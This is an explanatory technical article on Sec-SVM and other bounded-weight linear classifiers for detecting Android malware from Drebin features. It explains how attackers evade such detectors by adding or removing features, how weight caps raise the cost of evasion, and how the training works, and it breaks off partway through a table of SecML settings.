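# Bounded-weight secure linear classifiers for Android malware detection

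## What a linear Android malware detector computes and what an attacker can change

A bounded-weight secure linear classifier detects malware by giving each property of an app, such as permission to send text messages, a number called a weight. It then adds up the weights of the properties the app has. Training keeps each weight between a lower and an upper limit so that no single property counts for much. The aim is to make malware authors change many properties of an app to escape detection.

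The best-known example is Sec-SVM, from 2017. It builds on Drebin, a 2014 Android malware detector whose way of describing an app is still common in research. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) chose this feature extractor for their experiments in *More Is Never Less* partly because more detectors use it than any other Android feature extractor.

### The app file and Drebin's features

Android installs an app from an APK, an archive file that holds what the app needs at runtime (Android Developers, *Application fundamentals*). Drebin uses two files from this archive, the manifest and `classes.dex`. The manifest mainly lists the app's components (screens, background services, receivers for system events, and stores of shared data), the permissions and hardware it needs, and intent filters, which specify the kinds of message that can start a component (Android Developers, *App manifest overview*).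 `classes.dex` contains the compiled program, or bytecode.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracts eight sets of text strings from these two files using static analysis, which reads the files without running the app. In the table below, an API call is a request from the app's code to the operating system.

| Set | Source | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app requests | Telephony, camera, GPS |
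| S2 Requested permissions | Manifest | Permissions the app asks for | `SEND_SMS` |
| S3 App components | Manifest | Names of screens, services and so on | A service name that several variants of one malware family share |
| S4 Filtered intents | Manifest | Messages the app listens for | `BOOT_COMPLETED`, sent when the phone has started |
| S5 Restricted API calls | Bytecode | Calls that Android guards with a permission | `sendTextMessage` |
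| S6 Used permissions | Bytecode | Requested permissions that the code's calls make use of | `SEND_SMS`, if the code sends texts |
| S7 Suspicious API calls | Bytecode | Calls that malware often contains | `getDeviceId`, `Runtime.exec` |
| S8 Network addresses | Bytecode | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs in the code | The server that a trojan reports to |

The sets overlap on purpose. An app that sends texts can leave a trace in S1, S2, S5, S6 and S7 at once.

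Each distinct string is one feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. For example, five features could be, in order, the suspicious call `sendSMS`, the permission `SEND_SMS`, telephony hardware, the permission `DELETE_PACKAGES`, and use of the permission `VIBRATE`. A trojan with all of these except `DELETE_PACKAGES` has the vector x = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

Real vectors are far longer. Arp and colleagues had about 545,000 features, and *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports 1,461,078 from the training data of a recent competition. Almost all the entries for any one app are 0, so the software stores only the features that are present. Implementations vary. Herzog and colleagues used an extractor that sorts strings into nine categories, and many researchers keep only 10,000 features. A string that is not on the list of kept features has no weight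 and cannot affect the result. Herzog and colleagues found that with one such list of 10,000, the median app kept only 28% of its strings, even in the year that supplied the training data.

### The score and how training sets the weights

A linear detector turns the vector into a single score:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, one per feature, and w·x is the sum of the weights of the features present. A positive weight is evidence of malware, and a negative weight is evidence of a benign app. The constant b, called the bias, shifts every app's score by the same amount. The detector labels an app as malware if its score is zero or more. Arp and colleagues left out b and compared the sum with a threshold t, which is equivalent to setting b = −t.

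For the trojan above, suppose the five weights are 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.58 and −0.60, and b is −1.00. `DELETE_PACKAGES` is absent, so its 0.58 drops out:

f(x) = 1.12 + 0.84 + 0.57 − 0.60 − 1.00 = 0.93

The score is above zero, so the detector classifies the app as malware. The positive numbers are average contributions that Arp and colleagues reported for two malware families, the first three for FakeInstaller and the fourth for GoldDream. The −0.60 and the bias are invented for the example.

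Drebin learns w and b with a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM. It needs n training apps with known labels, where yᵢ is +1 if app i is malware and −1 if it is benign. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, the paper that introduced Sec-SVM, write the training problem as finding the w and b that minimise

½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

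The first term is half the sum of the squared weights. It penalises large weights, which helps keep the detector from fitting chance patterns in the training apps. The second term adds up the hinge loss over all n apps. An app's loss is zero if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise it is the amount by which the score falls short of that. The trojan with score 0.93 has a loss of 0.07, while a benign app with the same score would have a loss of 1.93. C sets how much these errors matter relative to the weight penalty. Demontis and colleagues used C = 1, after finding that C hardly affected accuracy except at high values, where the detector overfitted. Geometrically, w and b define a flat boundary between the two classes, and minimising the sum of the two terms gives the boundary with the widest margin, allowing for some errors.

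The squared penalty slightly favours spreading weight across features, because one weight of 2 adds 4 to the sum of squares while two weights of 1 add only 2. But it doesn't cap any weight, so a weight can still grow large when its feature separates the training apps well. Training also assumes that the training apps are representative of later ones, and an attacker who modifies malware to evade the detector breaks that assumption.

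### Why Drebin uses such a simple model

Arp and colleagues wanted a detector that runs on the phone because Android lets people install apps from unofficial markets and web pages, where an official store's scanner can't check them. Monitoring apps while they ran put too much load on phones, and even static analysis had to be quick, since users might skip a slow check.

A weighted sum suits these limits. A separate computer trains the model, and the phone downloads only the finished version, which is about 280 kilobytes. On five popular devices, Drebin took an average of 10 seconds to analyze each app. A desktop computer took 750 milliseconds per app, fast enough to scan 100,000 apps in under a day. Despite the model's simplicity, Drebin detected 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the benign apps in a test on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, none of them altered to evade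 it.

The sum also makes each decision easy to explain. The software selects the features whose weights pushed the app most strongly towards being classed as malware, and describes them using sentence templates, such as "the app uses the camera". For one sample of GoldDream, a trojan that asks for 16 permissions on installation, the explanation highlighted that it sends texts and contacts an outside server.

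Ideally, Arp and colleagues would have learned logical rules, for example that a certain permission is suspicious in combination with certain hardware. Such rules are hard to infer from data, so they used a weighted sum instead. In a weighted sum, a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever else the app contains, so the code that makes a phone vibrate lowers the score by 0.60 in a trojan just as it does in a game. Herzog and colleagues trace the weakness of these detectors to this property, because benign features that an attacker adds can cancel malicious evidence that is still there. They point out that spam filters had the same problem more than twenty years ago, when Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get through by padding a message with words typical of legitimate email. Arp and colleagues also knew of the risk and hoped that frequent retraining would limit it.

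### Which changes leave the app working

A modified app is useless to an attacker if it no longer works as intended, which rules out many changes that would lower the detector's score.

An attacker can usually add features without breaking the app. An extra permission in the manifest does not affect what the app already does, and neither does extra code that never runs. But a defender can look for permissions that the app never uses, or discard code that nothing calls before extracting features. An attacker who expects such checks has to add code that runs, or at least appears to, which takes much more care to do without breaking the app. Demontis and colleagues conclude that adding a large number of features may not always be feasible.

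An attacker usually can't remove features from the manifest without breaking the malware. A trojan that gives up the permission to send texts can no longer send them. According to Android Developers, an app's attempts to use a protected function fail without the permission. Removing an intent filter similarly stops the app from responding to the events that start its components. An attacker can rename some components, as long as the names in the manifest and the code match, but can't rename those through which Android starts the app.

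An attacker can remove features from an app's bytecode, but doing so is risky. The attacker might hide a network address or an API call, for instance by encrypting it, but the code that recovers it needs other calls, which can look more suspicious than the original. Drebin records several such calls in set S7. Android also verifies an app's code and closes the app if it finds an error, so one mistake can break the app.

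Demontis and colleagues therefore simulate one attacker who can only add features, but can add any of them, and another who can also remove features from the bytecode, but not from the manifest. Herzog and colleagues allow only additions. In all of these cases, the positive weights on permissions, hardware and intent filters stay in the score, and the attacker has to outweigh them by adding features with negative weights.

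Malware can also disguise itself more heavily, by encrypting nearly all its code or downloading it after installation. This leaves little code for static analysis to examine, however well the designer has chosen the weights. Demontis and colleagues set these cases aside, arguing that such techniques tend to leave traces of their own, which should prompt analysis that runs the app. That seems reasonable, but it means Sec-SVM protects against only some of the techniques malware authors use.

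### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs some idea of the weights to lower the score efficiently. Demontis and colleagues grade attackers by how much they know about the training data, the features, and the classifier.

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector either leaves the malware unchanged or runs it through a general-purpose obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read. Any effect on the detector's score is accidental.

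A mimicry attacker knows which features the detector uses and has a separate collection of malware and benign apps, but doesn't know the detector's weights. To estimate each weight roughly, the attacker takes the share of malware that has the feature minus the share of benign apps that have it. A feature found in 5% of malware and 40% of benign apps gets an estimate of −0.35. Changes based on these estimates make the malware look more like a benign app.

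An attacker with a substitute model also knows the learning algorithm. This attacker trains a copy of the detector on other data and uses the copy's weights. How well the attack works depends on how closely those weights match the detector's.

Perfect knowledge means the attacker knows everything about the detector, including the trained weights. Demontis and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but use it because it gives an upper bound on the damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) assumes it because of Kerckhoffs' principle, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

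In the competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues entered, the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector. The attacker knows the Drebin features and can submit any number of inputs and see their scores, but cannot see inside the model. For a linear detector, this is close to perfect knowledge, because if two inputs differ in one feature, the difference between their raw scores is that feature's weight.

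### Feature space and problem space

Researchers can simulate an attack in two places. A feature-space attack edits the vector of 0s and 1s directly, without building an app. It starts from the vector x of a malicious app and searches for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) negative, within rules such as "no permission may go from 1 to 0". This takes little work, and for a linear detector with known weights it is easy to find the best change exactly.

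A problem-space attack modifies the app itself, and the detector then extracts features from the modified app. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for such an attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the app must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender applies before classification.

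There is no general way to turn a modified feature vector back into an app. If the attacker adds one API call, a working call may need parameters and supporting code, which bring in features the attacker did not choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If η stands for them, the detector scores x + δ + η instead of x + δ, and η can raise or lower the score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues note that a vector that gets past the detector may not correspond to any working app, and their competition tests attacks on feature vectors and attacks on apps separately.

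Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists under rules that allow everything the attacker can really do. A detector that withstands every feature change allowed by those rules is therefore also safe from real modified apps. However, a successful feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space attack, because there may be no app with the modified feature vector.

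Most feature-space robustness tests cap the number of features an attacker can change, so their guarantee covers only real attacks that stay under the cap. Copying a block of code from a benign app can add many features in one step. The number of features changed is therefore a rough guide to the attacker's effort, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such limits are less relevant in the problem space.

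### Too much weight on too few features

Few of Drebin's features carry much information. Demontis and colleagues found more than a million features in their data and kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. The ordinary SVM relied heavily on a small number of those 10,000, and its largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5.

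*Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for SecML, a library that tests the security of machine-learning models, shows the same pattern in individual apps. It trains a linear SVM on a small sample of the Drebin data with 1,227,080 features and breaks down the scores of two apps. In the malicious app, ten features account for 67% of the total contribution, counting positive and negative contributions alike, and a single call that looks up the network operator accounts for 15%. In the benign app, the top ten account for 48%. Two apps are weak evidence of a general pattern. The percentages also cover only features already present in each app, while an attacker who can only add features needs absent ones with large negative weights.

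The trojan in the worked example scored 0.93. If the detector gives a weight of −1.00 to a feature the trojan lacks, adding that one feature lowers the score to −0.07. The detector then classifies the trojan as benign, even though the trojan still has all the features that raised its score. Sec-SVM addresses this problem by training the same SVM under a box constraint, which sets a lower and an upper limit on every weight.

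## Why limiting the largest weight raises the cost of evasion

Adding feature k to an app changes the score by the feature's weight, wₖ, and removing it changes the score by −wₖ. Either way, the score can fall by at most |wₖ|, the size of the weight regardless of its sign. Let M be the largest such size in the whole detector. One change then lowers the score by at most M, and K changes lower it by at most K × M. To bring a score of f(x) below zero, an attacker therefore needs

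K × M > f(x), which means K > f(x) / M

This lower bound on the evasion cost holds however much the attacker knows. An attacker who knows every weight can find the best changes sooner, but no single change can lower the score by more than M. The doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018) gives a general form for features that are not just 0 or 1, in which the score falls by at most M times the sum of the absolute changes to the features. For Drebin's features, that sum is the number of features changed.

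An operator may set the threshold above zero, for instance to flag only 1% of benign apps. The same argument then applies, with the score minus the threshold in place of f(x).

### How sensitive the score is to each change

Demontis and colleagues reach the same limit by a slightly different route, which also shows where it is loose. They define the detector's sensitivity as the average drop in the score per changed feature:

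Δf = (f(x) − f(x′)) / K

Here x is the original malware and x′ the modified version. In the worst case, the K changed features are the ones with the K largest absolute weights. If |w₍₁₎| is the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| the second largest and so on, then

Δf ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎| = M

The usual name for M is the maximum norm of w, written ‖w‖∞.

Suppose the three largest absolute weights are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Three changes can lower the score by at most 1.8, whereas K × M would allow 3.0. The two figures agree only when the K largest weights are equal. In a detector with many weights at the cap, f(x) / M is therefore close to the number of changes needed to evade detection, provided the attacker can change those features.

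To compare detectors on the same scale, Demontis and colleagues divide all the weights by the sum of their absolute values. M then ranges from 1/d, when all d features have weights of the same size, to 1, when a single feature has all the weight. With 10,000 features, the minimum is 0.0001. Earlier researchers had spread the weights more evenly, for example by averaging many SVMs trained on random subsets of the features, on the intuition that attackers would then have to change more features. The inequality supports that intuition and shows that the largest weight is the quantity to control.

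### Why the cap alone is not enough

Suppose a malicious app scores 1.5 and lacks two features with weights of −1.0 and −0.6. Adding both lowers its score to −0.1. The first row of this table shows that case, and the other rows show what happens when the weights are smaller in magnitude.

| Detector | Score | Drops available | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.5 | 1.0, then 0.6 | 2 |
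| Every weight capped at 0.1, same score | 1.5 | 0.1 each | 16 |
| Every weight capped at 0.1, lower score | 0.3 | 0.1 each | 4 |
| No cap, all weights and the bias divided by 10 | 0.15 | 0.10, then 0.06 | 2 |

In the second row, fifteen changes bring the score to exactly zero, which still counts as malware, so the attacker needs a sixteenth.

The detector in the last row has the same largest weight as the two capped ones, but it is as easy to evade as the first. Dividing everything by ten also divides the score by ten and changes no decisions. How hard a detector is to evade depends on the ratio of the score to the largest weight, so a cap helps only to the extent that malware scores shrink by a smaller factor than the largest weight does.

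The hinge loss counteracts such shrinking because it penalises any malicious training app that scores below 1, whatever the cap. When large weights are not allowed, training has to build up the score from many small ones. Drebin's overlapping feature sets make this easier. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, the mean largest absolute weight was about 0.5 for Sec-SVM, 1 for an average of 50 SVMs and 2.5 for the ordinary SVM. By the bound, an app that scores exactly 1 under each detector needs at least three changes to evade Sec-SVM, two to evade the averaged SVMs and one to evade the ordinary SVM.

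Some malware has too few suspicious features to reach a score of 1 under a tight cap. With a cap of 0.1, six such features add at most 0.6 to the score. The box constraint does not limit the bias b, but raising b also raises the scores of benign apps. The result for such malware is closer to the third row of the table, where the cap raises the number of changes needed for evasion from two to four. If the score drops below zero, the detector misses the app even without an attack.

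### One limit for additions, another for removals

The two limits in the box constraint protect against different attacks. Adding a feature lowers the score only if its weight is negative, and by no more than the size of the lower limit. Removing a feature lowers the score only if its weight is positive, and by no more than the upper limit. An attacker who adds a features and removes r of them therefore needs

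a × |lower limit| + r × upper limit > f(x)

With limits of −0.1 and 0.5, hiding an app that scores 1.5 takes at least 16 additions or 4 removals.

Demontis and colleagues' tuning produced limits of this shape, with the upper limit larger in magnitude. When they simulated attackers who could both add and remove features, the attacks on Sec-SVM mostly removed them, while those on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. The attacks on Sec-SVM most often changed a call that looks up the network operator, which appeared in 46% of the malware. Because most of Sec-SVM's weights were about the same size, the attacks most often removed features that are common in malware.

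The limits can also differ between features, which is why Demontis and colleagues chose a box constraint over a penalty on the largest weight. A trojan can't give up a permission it needs, so the attacker can't exploit a large positive weight on that permission, and its upper limit could be high. In their experiments, though, they used the same pair of limits for all 10,000 features, so their results don't show how much separate limits would help.

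If the lower limit is zero, no weight is negative, so adding any number of features cannot lower the score or evade detection. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove more generally that a detector is safe from a given set of modifications if those modifications can only raise feature values and the score never falls when a feature value rises. As *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out, an attacker can then succeed only by removing features associated with malware.

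The drawback of removing negative weights is that benign features no longer count as evidence that an app is safe. Herzog and colleagues compared detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Drebin scored 30.5%, Sec-SVM 26.9%, and a version of Drebin without negative weights 23.6%. Their attacks only added features, and none evaded the version without negative weights. Sec-SVM's negative lower limit makes each addition less effective, but a simulated attacker with full knowledge of the weights and up to 100 pieces of benign code to add still evaded it every time.

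### The connection with noisy training data

A result about noisy data gives another reason to limit the largest weight. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) imagine an adversary who can alter the training examples within a budget c for the whole training set. The SVM must minimise the hinge loss under the worst alterations the budget allows. They prove that this is equivalent to training on the unaltered examples with an added penalty on the weights.

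The proof has two main steps. Altering an example raises its hinge loss by at most the resulting change in its score, so the total loss can rise by no more than the largest change in score that the whole budget can buy. The adversary can always achieve that rise by spending everything on one example that the detector already misclassifies, because there the loss grows one for one with the change in score. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus the largest change in score that the budget can buy. This amount is the penalty, and it depends on what the budget limits:

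| What the budget limits | The adversary's best use of it | Penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | Spend it all on the heaviest feature | c × largest absolute weight | Similar sizes |
| Euclidean length of the change | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | c × square root of the sum of squared weights | Those of an ordinary SVM |
| Largest change to any one feature | Change every feature by the full amount | c × sum of the absolute weights | Many exact zeros |

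Malware authors who want to change as few features as possible fit the first row. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) conclude in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the best penalty against these attackers is the one on the largest absolute weight.

Sec-SVM replaces this penalty with a box constraint and keeps the squared-weight term of the ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues call the box "essentially equivalent" to adding the penalty, which is correct when the box limits every weight to between −M and M. The training problem is convex, meaning that every local minimum is global, and in such problems each cap M corresponds to some penalty strength that gives the same weights. Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies with the squared term, because it allows any other function of w and b in the training objective. But the theorem doesn't determine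 which noise budget a given cap corresponds to, since that depends on the data.

The squared term penalises every weight, so when the limits are loose, Sec-SVM can keep the weights of weakly informative features well within them. With a penalty on the largest weight alone, most weights tend to end up at the maximum size, because raising them to match the largest adds no penalty. As the limits tighten, more of Sec-SVM's weights end up at the upper or lower limit.

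In other respects, the theorem matches evasion only partly. It requires noise that can raise scores as easily as lower them. Unequal limits correspond to lopsided noise, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the version of Sec-SVM that Demontis and colleagues arrived at by tuning. It also assumes training data that no linear detector can separate perfectly. Its adversary has to divide a fixed total amount of change among all the examples, including benign ones, whereas a real attacker modifies malware and can apply the full amount to each app. Demontis notes that later work allows for different amounts of noise in the two classes by penalizing their errors differently, but found that this improved security only slightly. The bound f(x) / M needs none of these conditions and gives a figure for each app, so it is more useful for judging a particular detector.

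### Security against sparsity

A detector is sparse if most of its weights are exactly zero. Sparse detectors suit phones because they need less memory and are easier to interpret. Capping the weights tends to make a detector less sparse, because it has to use many features.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of weights that are zero, and weight evenness as

E = (sum of the absolute weights) / (d × M)

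Evenness, E, is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and 1/d if only one of them is not zero. Sparsity conflicts with evenness. If a share S of the weights is zero, E can't exceed 1 − S, because the remaining (1 − S) × d weights are at most M each. For example, a detector with 90% of its weights at zero has an evenness of at most 10%.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues trained SVMs with several penalties on two tasks, detecting malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts and spam from the presence of 200 words. One penalty was their own compromise, the octagonal penalty, which is a weighted average of the largest absolute weight and the sum of the absolute weights. The thesis gives these figures:

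| Penalty on | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| Squared weights (ordinary SVM) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

Against simulated attackers with perfect knowledge, the SVM with a penalty on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. The octagonal version was also reasonably robust, even though 69% of its PDF weights were zero. Its evenness was 29%, close to the 31% possible with that many zeros, so most of its remaining weights must have been near the maximum, and it relied on those features almost equally.

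Evenness is an imperfect guide to security, though. On the PDF files, the octagonal version was harder to evade than the ordinary SVM despite having lower evenness. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, so only negative weights could help it, but E counts positive and negative weights alike. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, found something similar for Android detectors, including Sec-SVM. They measured how evenly various explanation methods spread the credit for a decision across the features. Evenness measured with the simplest method, which for a linear detector uses only the weights, was not a reliable guide to robustness, but evenness measured with methods that also consider which features an app contains was strongly correlated with it.

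The loss of clear explanations may matter more than having to store all the weights, which is unlikely to be a problem for a detector with 10,000 features. If dozens of an app's features are tied at the cap, the choice of which to list in Drebin's explanation is close to arbitrary. The call that looks up the network operator had 0.17% of the total absolute weight in the ordinary SVM and 0.04% in Sec-SVM.

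### When changes differ in cost

Every change counts equally in the bound, but some are much harder to make than others. In an example Gimenez and colleagues give from Windows malware, standard tools can add sections to a program automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

The bound is easy to adapt if the designer can quantify the effort pₖ needed to change each feature k. Evasion then takes more total effort than f(x) divided by the largest value of |wₖ| / pₖ, so the limit on each weight should be proportional to pₖ. If hiding a call takes five times as much work as adding a permission, an upper limit of 0.5 on the call's weight protects as well as a lower limit of −0.1 on the permission's. Demontis and colleagues suggest something similar, with larger weights for features that are harder to manipulate.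 But they think treating all features alike may be better in practice, because it is difficult to tell which ones are harder to change.

Requiring more feature changes doesn't make evasion harder when an attacker can make them all by copying in one block of code. Suppose a block adds 20 features with weights of −0.1 each. The score falls by 2.0 in one step, enough to hide the app that needed 16 separate changes in the table above. The bound on the number of features still holds, since 20 is more than 15. Gimenez and colleagues argue that the size of a modification hardly matters to malware authors as long as the program still works, and they count Sec-SVM among the defences that protect only against small changes.

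## Training a detector with capped weights

Sec-SVM minimises the same quantity as the ordinary SVM, which is half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the total hinge loss. The only addition is the box constraint

lbₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ ubₖ for every feature k

where lbₖ and ubₖ are the lower and upper limits on the weight of feature k. The designer fixes these before training, usually after comparing several pairs on held-out apps.

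### From app files to 10,000 features

Demontis and colleagues worked with 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They counted an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs they drew 30,000 apps at random for training and extracted Drebin's strings from them. They then ranked the million or so features by

|share of malicious apps with the feature − share of benign apps with the feature|

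and kept the top 10,000. A mimicry attacker estimates weights from the same difference, so one with a similar collection of apps could guess many of the selected features. The ranking was stable, with the same features coming out on top in all ten runs.

The main reason to select features is to save memory and computing time. At four bytes per entry, a full table of 30,000 apps and a million features takes about 120 gigabytes, while a table with 10,000 features takes 1.2 gigabytes. The features should be selected using only the training apps, because otherwise information from the test apps leaks into the detector.

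The ranking doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can change a feature. Of the 10,000 features that Demontis and colleagues kept, 6,990 came from the bytecode, including 3,777 network addresses and 3,029 suspicious API calls. An attacker can remove bytecode features as well as add them. The researchers also trained a version on 10,000 manifest features alone, since an attacker can't remove those, but it detected significantly less malware.

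Pierazzi and colleagues selected their 10,000 features with a linear model that penalises squared weights. Such a model evaluates the features jointly, whereas the difference in frequencies scores each feature separately. This selection also reduced accuracy only slightly.

### The training loop

Demontis and colleagues train Sec-SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the training apps:

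1. Choose random starting weights within the limits, and a random bias.
2. Draw a random subset of the training apps and compute their scores.
3. Find the apps in the subset with a hinge loss above zero, meaning those with yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1.
4. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the weights it is w − C Σ yᵢ xᵢ, and for the bias it is −C Σ yᵢ, where both sums run over the apps from step 3.
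5. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by the step size, from the weights and the bias.
6. Move every weight that is now outside its limits back to the nearest limit.
7. Recompute the objective. Stop if it has changed by less than a small tolerance, and otherwise return to step 2.

Without step 6, this procedure trains an ordinary SVM. Step 6 adds little computation because each limit applies to a single weight, so the software can check the weights one at a time.

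Suppose a detector has two features with weights 0.45 and −0.2, a bias of 0, C = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The subset contains one malicious app, which has both features. Its score is 0.25, which is less than 1, so it has a loss. The gradient for the weights is (0.45 − 1, −0.2 − 1) = (−0.55, −1.2), and for the bias it is −1. With a cap of 0.5 in both directions, training proceeds like this:

| Stage | First weight | Second weight | Bias | App's score |
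|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After the step | 0.505 | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| After applying the cap | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| After a second step and the cap | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.2 | 0.728 |

In the second step the first weight can't rise, so the increase in the score comes only from the other weight and the bias. In real training, benign apps would push the bias back down, and the weights on the other features would have to make up the difference. This is why the cap has to apply during training. Trimming an ordinary SVM's large weights after training lowers the scores of malware without adjusting the other weights to compensate.

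Demontis and colleagues set the step size to γ × 0.5 × 2^(−0.01t) / √n, where t counts the steps so far and n is the number of training apps. At each step they search for a good γ among the multiples of 10 from 10 to 70. For a given γ, the step size halves every 100 steps. With 30,000 apps, the first step size is between about 0.03 and 0.20. They chose these settings by trial on part of the training data.

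### What the finished weights look like

The exact solution of the training problem has a simple form. Give each training app a number aᵢ that is 1 if the app has a loss, 0 if its score is beyond 1 on the correct side, and something in between if its score is exactly at that margin. Then each weight is

wₖ = C Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢₖ, moved to the nearest limit if it falls outside

This follows from setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each weight to zero, or setting the weight to its limit if the derivative doesn't reach zero within the allowed range. The sum is roughly the number of malicious apps minus the number of benign apps, counting only apps that have feature k and a nonzero loss.

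With C = 1 and a cap of 0.5, a surplus of one hard app is enough to push a weight to its limit. With tens of thousands of training apps, many features are likely to have such a surplus. This helps explain why Demontis and colleagues found that almost all of Sec-SVM's weights were about the same size.

### Earlier ways to spread the weight

Spam filters had uneven weights long before Android detectors did. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up the weights of several hundred yes/no tests. Its developers adjust the learned weights by hand because they don't consider them reliable enough. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) looked for ways to automate this adjustment. They proposed that training should emphasize the features that separate the classes best less, and the weaker ones more.

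One method, averaging, trains several classifiers on different random subsets of the features and averages their weights. When a subset lacks a strong feature, the classifier trained on it gives weaker features more weight to compensate. The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, so it takes longer to train than a single one but no longer to run.

In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) compared averaging over random feature subsets with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the training examples. They trained spam filters on 20,000 emails and 20,000 words. Their measure of evenness differs from E, but also gives 1 when all weights are the same size, and gives 0 when one feature has all the weight.

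| Spam filter | Evenness |
|---|---|
| One SVM | 0.233 |
| 5 SVMs, each with 30% of the words | 0.192 |
| 20 SVMs, each with 30% of the words | 0.251 |
| 20 SVMs, each with a sample 30% the size of the training set | 0.274 |

Any gains in the uniformity of the weights were small, and with only five SVMs, random feature subsets made the weights less uniform. Bagging made the SVM harder for a simulated attacker with perfect knowledge to evade, but random feature subsets never did, even when they made the weights slightly more uniform.

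Demontis and colleagues combined the two methods in their comparison with Sec-SVM, averaging 50 SVMs that each used 80% of the training apps and 50% of the features. This ensemble performed best on unmodified apps, detecting over 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Its largest weight was smaller than a single SVM's, but partly because each feature is in only about half the SVMs. If those SVMs give a feature a weight of 2, its average across all 50 is about 1. The designer also can't set the largest weight in advance.

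### Penalising the largest weight

Another option is to replace the squared-weight term with the largest absolute weight, M. Demontis, Russu and colleagues did this for spam and PDF malware. The training problem is then to minimise

M + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to −M ≤ wₖ ≤ M for every feature, and to ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) for every training example. At the solution, ξᵢ equals the hinge loss of example i. Everything here is linear, so this is a linear program, and standard software can solve it and confirm that the solution is optimal. Gradient descent gives no such confirmation.

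One drawback is that the program would have 40,002 unknowns for 30,000 apps and 10,000 features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues trained on 500 examples at a time, with at most 200 features for spam and PDF files and 784 for images of handwritten digits, so their experiments don't show how long a program of that size would take to solve. The designer also controls M only indirectly, through C, and gets the same limit for additions and removals. A box constraint lets the designer set both limits directly.

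### Separate limits for groups of features

Melis and colleagues describe the limits as application-dependent. A natural way to group the features is by what an attacker can do to each one. Every weight needs a lower limit, but only the weights of removable features, those from the bytecode and some component names, need an upper limit.

If the weights of the other features have no upper limit, the bound on the number of changes needed to evade detection should use the largest drop in score that an allowed change can cause, not the largest weight. The scheme depends on the designer correctly judging what attackers can remove, because a mistake about one heavily weighted feature brings back the weakness that the cap is meant to fix. Designers can also set limits according to how stable each feature is over time.

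### Detectors that are not linear

A kernel SVM scores an app by its similarity to training apps, measured by a function called a kernel. It can learn that two features are suspicious only in combination, but it usually has no per-feature weights to cap. To get around this, Demontis and colleagues suggest describing each app by its similarities to a set of reference apps and training Sec-SVM on those numbers.

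When a detector weights an app's similarities to reference apps, capping each weight at M doesn't limit the drop in the score to M per feature changed. The common RBF kernel, for example, gives two apps a similarity of exp(−γD), where D is the number of yes/no features in which they differ and γ is a constant chosen by the designer. Changing one feature raises or lowers D by one for every reference app, so it changes all the similarities at once. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, makes a similar point about sparse changes and concludes that for nonlinear detectors the choice of kernel matters more than the penalty on the weights.

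In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) defended kernel classifiers without extending the cap to them. They chose the kernel and its settings, and penalized errors on the two classes differently, so that the boundary enclosed the benign examples more tightly. An attacker then has to make malware closely resemble benign files to evade detection. They tested this on spam and PDF malware, so its value for Android is less clear.

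### The SecML implementation

SecML includes Sec-SVM as a ready-made Python class, `CClassifierSecSVM`, with these settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
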